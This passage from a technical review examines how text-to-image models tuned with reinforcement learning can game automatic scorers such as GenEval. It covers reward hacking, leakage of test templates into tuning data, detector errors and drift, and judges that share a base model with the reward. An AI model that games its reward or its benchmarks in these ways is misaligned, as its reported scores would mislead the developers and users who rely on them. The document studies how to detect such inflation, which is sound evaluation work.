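The 26-point gain rules out memorisation of particular objects as the main explanation. Learning about direction also carried over, since the ratio of position accuracy to two-object accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.89. In another test, training a model to draw two, three or four objects raised its accuracy on five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. The skill extended to larger numbers, but accuracy there was still far below accuracy on the numbers used in training.

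However, both tests use GenEval's prompt style and automatic scoring. Mask2Former can detect all 80 classes, so a plain style that makes objects used in training easier to detect should do the same for objects that weren't. Some of the improvement in counting and two-object scenes could come from this style.

T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, is a stronger test because its objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts. Liu and colleagues scored the model that had reached 0.95 on GenEval:

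| | Original model | Tuned on GenEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D spatial relations | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 |
| Numeracy | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.083 |
| 3D spatial relations | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 |

The skill with the largest share of the training prompts improved the most. Performance on relations such as one person talking to another, which GenEval never tests, hardly changed. This pattern is more consistent with a model that learned particular skills than with one whose images became easier for any scorer to read.

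The gains on GenEval transfer unevenly to T2I-CompBench++. Counting rose by 45 points on GenEval, but numeracy rose by only 8 on T2I-CompBench++. Attribute binding rose by 34 points on GenEval, while colour, the closest category on the other test, rose by 4. Because the scales and prompts differ, and the original model already scored 0.80 on colour, these gaps do not measure how much of the GenEval gain is false. They still show that a rise from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval overstates the improvement a user should expect on other prompts. T2I-CompBench++ also uses an object detector, different from GenEval's, for its spatial and numeracy prompts, so a style that suits detectors in general could still raise those scores.

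### Training on many rewards at once

A developer can add GenEval to a preference reward to stop composition from getting worse. Zheng and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, text-rendering accuracy, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, with equal weights. They trained in stages. The first used the three model-based scores on ordinary prompts for 800 updates, and later stages added the GenEval reward or the text reward on matching prompts. They held out Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward:

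| | Used in joint training? | Original, with guidance | PickScore only | All five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Text-rendering accuracy | yes | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | yes | 22.34 | 24.03 | 23.80 |
| CLIPScore | yes | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.293 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 0.279 | 0.315 | 0.331 |
| Aesthetic Score | no | 5.36 | 6.17 | 6.01 |
| ImageReward | no | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
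| UnifiedReward | no | 3.03 | 3.40 | 3.49 |

The joint model is probably the better one to use. Compared with the PickScore-only run, it scored 0.23 lower on PickScore and 41 points higher on GenEval. Because its images have to satisfy five scorers, it also has less room to exploit an error that only one of them makes.

But the evidence that it has not hacked its rewards is weaker. All three held-out scores rose, but they also rose in the PickScore-only run, where GenEval fell below the guided original's score, so their rise cannot rule out a similar problem here. GenEval can no longer serve as an independent check because it is one of the rewards. Four of the five rewards also rely at least partly on CLIP, so an error common to CLIP models could raise several of them together.

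Each time developers add a benchmark to the reward, they therefore need a different one to keep the check independent. For Zheng and colleagues' model, a composition test with different prompts and a different scorer, such as T2I-CompBench++, would be more informative than a fourth preference score. A blind human comparison on detailed prompts would show whether the pictures had become simpler.

### GenEval-like prompts in tuning data

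GenEval can also stop being an independent test even if no reward includes it. Before preference tuning, developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on a curated set of prompts and images, such as BLIP3o-60k, for which GPT-4o generated images from captions covering scenes, objects and human gestures. If some captions in such a set follow GenEval's templates, this fine-tuning trains the model on the test's format.

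Removing matching prompts may not be enough, because practice with the templates can carry over to new prompts. Liu and colleagues' model gained 26 points when tested on 20 objects that were absent from its training prompts. However, they optimised GenEval's reward directly, whereas instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example images. The effect of instruction tuning may therefore be much larger or smaller, and the experiment does not measure how much BLIP3o-60k inflates a score.

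A higher GenEval score after tuning on GPT-4o's images could also reflect a real improvement, because GPT-4o composes scenes well. To tell which explanation is right, a developer could train one model on the full set and another on a version with the template-like captions replaced by other captions about several objects. If the first model leads on GenEval but not on reworded prompts for the same kinds of scenes, training on the template format inflated its score.

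Language-model researchers have a simpler correction for leaked test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) identifies the leaked items for each model, sets the model's scores on them to zero and still divides by the original number of items. If 30 of GenEval's 100 position prompts had leaked and a model passed them all, its position score would fall by 0.30 and its overall score by 0.05. This correction is harsh, because the model might have passed some of those prompts anyway. For GenEval it would also miss the main problem, since a training set can contain thousands of prompts in the same format without exactly matching any test prompt.

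Fine-tuning data can depend on GenEval's detector-based scorer as well as its prompts. As a comparison for their own method, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the highest-reward image in each group. The fine-tuning loss contains no reward, but on the GenEval task the scorer selected every training image. A model tuned this way can learn to produce whatever the scorer scores highly, just as a model trained by reinforcement learning can.

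Leakage in the starting model makes a later drop in GenEval harder to interpret. If a model reached 0.90 partly through training on the templates, and tuning on PickScore then lowers it to 0.80, the model may have lost composition skill in general, or only a narrow adaptation to prompts beginning "a photo of". Comparing the tuned model with the starting model does not resolve this ambiguity, because only the starting model was trained on the templates recently.

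### What to disclose when GenEval is held out

A reader can judge whether GenEval was independent of a tuning run only if the developer reports:

1. Every reward and data filter from every tuning stage, including the stages that produced the starting model, and whether any of them used GenEval's scorer or another object detector.
2. The tuning datasets, how many of their prompts follow GenEval's templates, and the rule for removing test prompts. "No overlap" could mean no identical sentences, no reordered versions or no shared objects.
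3. Any use of GenEval scores to choose checkpoints, reward weights or other settings.
4. The starting model's GenEval score under the same settings as the tuned model's.

Developers who start from someone else's model often cannot address the first two points about its earlier training. They can say so, and score both the starting model and the tuned model on prompts that describe the same scenes in different words, such as "to the left of the bear stands a bench" instead of "a photo of a bench left of a bear". If the starting model does much worse on the reworded prompts, its GenEval score probably depends on familiarity with the prompt template, and the reworded prompts give a fairer baseline for the tuning run.

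## Errors in GenEval's scorer and the benchmarks meant to replace it

Even if a developer keeps GenEval out of training, its results can mislead, because they depend on how accurately two older vision models recognize what is in the tuned model's images. Ghosh and colleagues measured that accuracy on image sources from 2022 and 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on images from newer models and found that GenEval now marks many correct images as wrong. It uses the term "benchmark drift" for a growing gap between a fixed scorer and human judgement.

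### The 2025 audit

Kamath and colleagues generated one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with each of eight models. For the six models trained on longer, more detailed prompts, they also generated one image from an expanded version of each prompt. Three annotators judged each image, which gave 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that complaints about quality would not affect the first answer. All three agreed on 85% of the images.

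These are the scores with the original prompts. The last column shows the gap that would appear if the scorer misjudged 12% of correct images and 12% of incorrect ones, whichever model made them:

| | GenEval | People | People minus GenEval | Gap with constant 12% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
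| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 10.3 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini highest.

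Kamath and colleagues trace the errors to the detector, which was trained on COCO photographs. Dining tables in COCO are usually seen from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a plain table from the side, the detector labelled it a bench. Bagel also correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO shows toothbrushes in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky. *Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that the detector often misses a green hot dog because food of that colour was rare in its training data.

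Some of the gap arises because the annotators and GenEval used different rules. The annotators could accept one object as "above" another if it was higher either in the picture or in the three-dimensional scene, while GenEval compares only the positions of two-dimensional bounding boxes. GenEval can fail an image of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap heavily.

Part of the growth in the gap would also have happened if the scorer had not become any less accurate. Let $H$ be the share of images that people accept. With a constant 12% error rate, the gap is

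$$0.12\,H - 0.12\,(1-H) = 0.12\,(2H-1),$$

because false failures come from correct images and false passes from incorrect ones. As models improve, there are more correct images to fail wrongly and fewer incorrect ones to pass wrongly. This formula comes within 1.5 points of the measured gap for six of the eight models. The 12% is a value chosen to fit the table, but the fit suggests that only FLUX.1 Dev and Gemini need a scorer that does worse on their images than on older ones. Their gaps exceed the formula by about 5 and 7 points, and sampling error in each gap is less than 2 points.

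The benchmark is now saturated by human judgement. With expanded prompts, annotators accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four newest models. It can still reveal damage, because a model at 95% can get much worse. But most of the failures that GenEval records for such a model are scoring errors. Gemini's images from expanded prompts scored 82.1 on GenEval and 96.7 with annotators, so at least four fifths of the failures GenEval recorded were wrong.

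### The EPIC audit

A later audit gives a similar figure. *EPIC* repeatedly edits or regenerates an image until it passes a set of automatic checks, and its images scored 0.90 on GenEval. The researchers then had a newer vision-language model, GPT-5.5, look at the 227 images that GenEval had failed:

| | Failed by GenEval | Correct according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 3 | 3 |
| Two object | 16 | 16 |
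| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| All tasks | 227 | 190 |

Counting those 190 images as correct would raise the score from 0.90 to 0.98. The true score may be below 0.98, because GPT-5.5 did not check the images that GenEval had passed.

The 84% in this audit is the share of GenEval's failures that GPT-5.5 judged to be correct images. If all of GenEval's passes and all of GPT-5.5's verdicts are right, GenEval wrongly failed 190 of 2,175 correct images, or about 9%, which is close to the 12% that fits most of the human audit. The share of false failures is so high mainly because few real failures remain.

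No people took part in this audit, and GPT-5.5 may be too lenient. *EPIC*'s checks had already filtered out the errors they could detect, so any that remain may be hard for any automatic judge to notice.

### When a fall in GenEval is a false alarm

If GenEval's score is $G = H - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the gap, then the change between an original model and a tuned one is

$$\Delta G = \Delta H - \Delta\delta.$$

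A change of style that confuses the detector can therefore lower the GenEval score even if people accept as many images as before. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) lists artistic styles that are rare in a detector's training data as one of the main causes of failure in scorers like GenEval.

The PickScore-tuned checkpoint's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.54, but the checkpoint could have lost no accuracy if the gap between its accuracy and its score grew by 9 points. An increase of that size is possible, since the gaps in the 2025 audit cover a range of 20 points. It would still be large for one tuning run, because the audit compared models with different designs and training data, whereas a tuned model starts from the original model's weights.

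People could check whether the checkpoint's lower GenEval score is real by rescoring the failures. GenEval failed about 37% of the original model's images and 46% of the checkpoint's. If all of GenEval's passes are correct, and people find that 20% of the original's failures and 36% of the checkpoint's should have passed, both corrected scores would be about 0.70 and scorer error would explain the whole fall. If the share is 20% for both models, the corrected fall would still be 7 points, so most of it would be real. With 150 failures sampled from each model, the standard error of the difference between the two shares would be about 5 points, small enough to tell these cases apart.

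The closest published test, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), examines a model tuned on GenEval's own reward. It compares Liu and colleagues' checkpoint with the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 new prompts written in GenEval's style. For each prompt, people judged one image from each model without knowing which was which. The original model's image was the one a vision-language model rated best out of 16. An automatic judge then scored the same images using GenEval's rules and colour classifier, with a newer detector, OWLv2, in place of Mask2Former.

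People accepted 75.9% of the tuned model's images and 70.4% of the original's, a lead of 5.5 points. Under the detector-based scorer, the lead was 10.8 points. The scorer passed 89.7% of the tuned model's correct images but 78.9% of the original's, so it missed correct images less often after tuning. This gap in pass rates was about 21 points on prompts with colours and about 5 on the others. Using a colour classifier trained elsewhere did not remove the gap. Larger objects cannot explain it either, because the tuned model drew smaller objects on average.

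In this case the scorer's errors favoured the tuned model, as expected after training on a similar scorer. Tuning on a preference reward could shift the errors in either direction. Bhatnagar's result shows that the shift can double an apparent difference, although the picked images are not a random sample of the original model's output. Nobody seems to have published a human rescoring of GenEval failures for a model tuned on a preference reward, so the cause of the PickScore checkpoint's fall remains unknown.

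### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a replacement. It has 800 templated prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 "atoms". An atom is an object, a count, an attribute or a relation, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Half of the 40 object types come from outside COCO, counts go up to seven, and the prompts add materials, patterns, depth ("behind") and actions ("chasing").

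The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, turns each atom into a question, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" A VQA judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers from the image. The score for atom $i$ is the probability $p_i$ that the judge gives to the right answer. Soft-TIFA combines the $N$ scores for an image in two ways:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

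The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many of the atoms are right. The geometric mean (GM) falls sharply if any atom is clearly wrong, so it estimates whether the whole image is right. The benchmark score is the average over all prompts.

If an image has five atoms and the judge gives four of them 0.95 and the last one 0.20, the arithmetic mean is $(4\times0.95+0.20)/5 = 0.80$ and the geometric mean is $(0.95^4\times0.20)^{1/5}\approx0.70$.

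Neither number is the probability that the whole image is correct. If the five answers were independent, that probability would be the product of their probabilities, about 0.16, and the geometric mean is its fifth root. The geometric mean can also rise without any change in the verdicts. If the weak atom's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.80, although the judge's probability that the atom is correct is still below 0.5.

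To test Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues had annotators mark every atom in the same eight models' images for half of the benchmark. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5% with the geometric mean and 93.0% with the arithmetic mean. VQAScore, which uses the same judge but a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4%.

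AUROC depends only on how the images rank, so a high value does not mean the score matches the share of correct images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a geometric mean of 44.6, but people found 31.0% of its images fully correct. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the figures were 22.8 and 14.3%. The judge's scores for actions are also much lower than people's, averaging 31.4 for the four newest models, compared with 65.0 from people.

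### Current scores on GenEval 2

The best human-judged result in Kamath and colleagues' study was 35.8% of images fully correct, for Qwen-Image with expanded prompts. Later papers report the geometric mean instead, so their scores are not comparable with that figure. These are some of them:

| | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 34.2 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 |
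| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 after training on a critic's corrections | 49.0 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B with repeated editing and regeneration | 71.5 |

The 49.0 comes from Li and colleagues and the 71.5 from *EPIC*, which used an average of 13.6 image generations or edits per prompt. The generators in the table are still far from saturating the benchmark with single images, but a system that can check and retry has come much closer.

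A difficult benchmark can miss reward hacking because scores start too low to fall much, the opposite of the problem with a saturated one. People judged 46% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images fully correct on three-atom prompts, but at most 4% on prompts with seven or more atoms. If tuning damaged such a model, its score would fall mainly on the shorter prompts. Reporting the score separately for each prompt length makes this drop visible.

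Harder tests make a decline in weaker models more difficult to detect. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts with demands such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of the scorable tasks, and FLUX.1 Dev did so in 3.5%. FLUX.1 Dev's score therefore has very little room to fall, although the benchmark can still measure progress among the best models.

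### The other successors

Several other benchmarks test composition with different scorers. The last column lists preference rewards that use a model from the same family as the scorer:

| | Scorer | Related rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Mask2Former, and CLIP for colours | PickScore, HPSv2 |
| GenEval 2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | HPSv3, UnifiedReward |
| GenEval++ | GPT-4.1 | none of those discussed here |
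| T2I-CompBench++ | BLIP for attributes, the detector UniDet for spatial relations | ImageReward |
| UniGenBench++ | Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-32B | HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, if Qwen is the judge |

Ye and colleagues introduced GenEval++, which has 280 prompts with more objects and attributes than GenEval's. GPT-4.1 scores each image against a checklist, and the image passes only if every item is right. Images in an anime style fail automatically because the prompts ask for photos. A reward that pushes a model towards illustration would therefore lower the model's GenEval++ score even if every object is correct.

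Papers that report a UniGenBench++ score need to name the judge. Marjit and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash as the benchmark's scorer, while *EPIC* used Qwen3-VL-32B, which it describes as the official evaluation model. Companies can also change or withdraw proprietary judges such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which may make old results impossible to reproduce.

Benchmarks that use a VQA judge can also drift. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen judges and found that, with VQAScore, each agreed less with people on image models released after it. Agreement fell less with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer in an unfamiliar image, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period.

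GenEval 2 scores also remain hard to interpret when training changes a model's style. In one experiment, Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a critic that favoured sunsets, and 99.6% of the tuned model's images had sunset light. Its GenEval 2 score fell from 19.6 to 16.0, whereas the same training method with an ordinary critic raised it to 28.5. None of the judge's questions are about lighting. The score does not show whether the model became worse at composition or the judge read the sunset images less accurately.

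Developers have also started to train on GenEval's successors. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) gives reinforcement-learning settings for GenEval, GenEval++ and another benchmark, TIIF.

### When the judge and the reward share a base model

Unlike GenEval's detector, a VQA judge may have a lot in common with a preference reward. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes UnifiedReward as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and HPSv3 also uses a Qwen vision-language model. GenEval 2's judge is a later Qwen vision-language model. A policy that learns to exploit a weakness of Qwen models could therefore raise both its training reward and its GenEval 2 score.

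*AutoRubric-T2I* uses Qwen3-VL models as reward judges, then evaluates the tuned image models on UniGenBench++. If Qwen3-VL-32B does the scoring there, the same network may even produce both the reward and the benchmark score. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) fine-tunes its judge from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, on more than 130,000 expert-annotated images. Those labels may correct some of the base model's errors, but the experiments with language-model rewards suggest that fine-tuning does not remove the effect of shared pretraining.

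Some evidence shows that optimising against one vision-language model can mislead another. In Bhatnagar's study, InternVL3.5-8B picked the best of 16 images from the original model, and Qwen3-VL-8B was a second automatic judge. Qwen passed 95% of the correct images from both the original and the tuned model, but it also passed 34.7% of the incorrect images picked from the original model, compared with 18.8% of the tuned model's incorrect images. As a result, Qwen's scores showed no lead for the tuned model, while human judges found a lead of 5.5 points. An incorrect image that one vision-language model ranks above 15 others often contains an error that such models fail to detect.

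The problem does not seem specific to one model family. Bhatnagar tried two more judges, one from a different family and one four times as large, and both also passed the incorrect picks. Choosing a judge with a different name may therefore give less protection than it appears to. The picker, InternVL3.5-8B, is built on a Qwen3 language model, so it was not fully separate from the Qwen judge. The experiment selected images without changing any weights, and tuning might exploit a judge more or less than selection does.

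Other results suggest that a shared family need not inflate scores much. Li and colleagues trained image models on corrections from Qwen3-VL-32B and tested them on GenEval 2 with its usual Qwen judge. They also used a judge based on InternVL3.5-38B, and ran the original GenEval. These are the gains over the starting models, in points:

| | GenEval 2, Qwen judge | GenEval 2, InternVL judge | GenEval |
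|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | +11.4 | +8.8 | +3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | +11.1 | +12.5 | +6.8 |
| FLUX.2-klein | +1.9 | +3.0 | +1.1 |

If errors shared by the critic and the judge had produced most of the gains, the gains should have been clearly larger under the Qwen judge than under the InternVL judge. This happened only for Qwen-Image-2512. The rise on GenEval is also useful evidence against that explanation because GenEval's detector belongs to neither model family, though the three scales are not directly comparable. The method also passes on only the correction of a specific error, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit the critic than a reward for the whole image would.

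*EPIC* includes a related comparison. Its standard version, which checks most requirements with detectors and similar tools, scores 71.5 on GenEval 2. The score fell to 63.7 when Qwen3-VL-32B did all the checking, even though that model is from the same family as GenEval 2's judge. Qwen3-VL-32B also accepted images sooner, after an average of 5.8 generations or edits instead of 13.6, so the score may be lower because the checker was too lenient and stopped too early.

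None of these experiments tunes a model on a preference reward and then tests it with a related judge. A direct test would tune one copy of a model on HPSv3 and another on PickScore, then have the Qwen judge and human raters score both copies' outputs on GenEval 2. If the Qwen judge overstates the improvement only for the HPSv3 copy, the likely cause is the base model that HPSv3 and the judge share. If it overstates the improvement for both copies, the weakness is probably common to many scorers.

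A better detector could avoid much of this dependence. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark whose prompts include things to leave out of the image, scores images with a newer detector-based system. On 600 images, the system's scores agreed with human labels about as well as those of the best VQA judge tested, Qwen3-VL-32B. The benchmark's prompts differ from GenEval's, so the result may not carry over to counting or position. Still, it suggests that GenEval's errors come more from an outdated detector than from the use of detection. Since GenEval's parts are replaceable, a developer could rescore saved images with a newer detector. The developer would need to check the new scorer against human labels on images from both the original and the tuned model.
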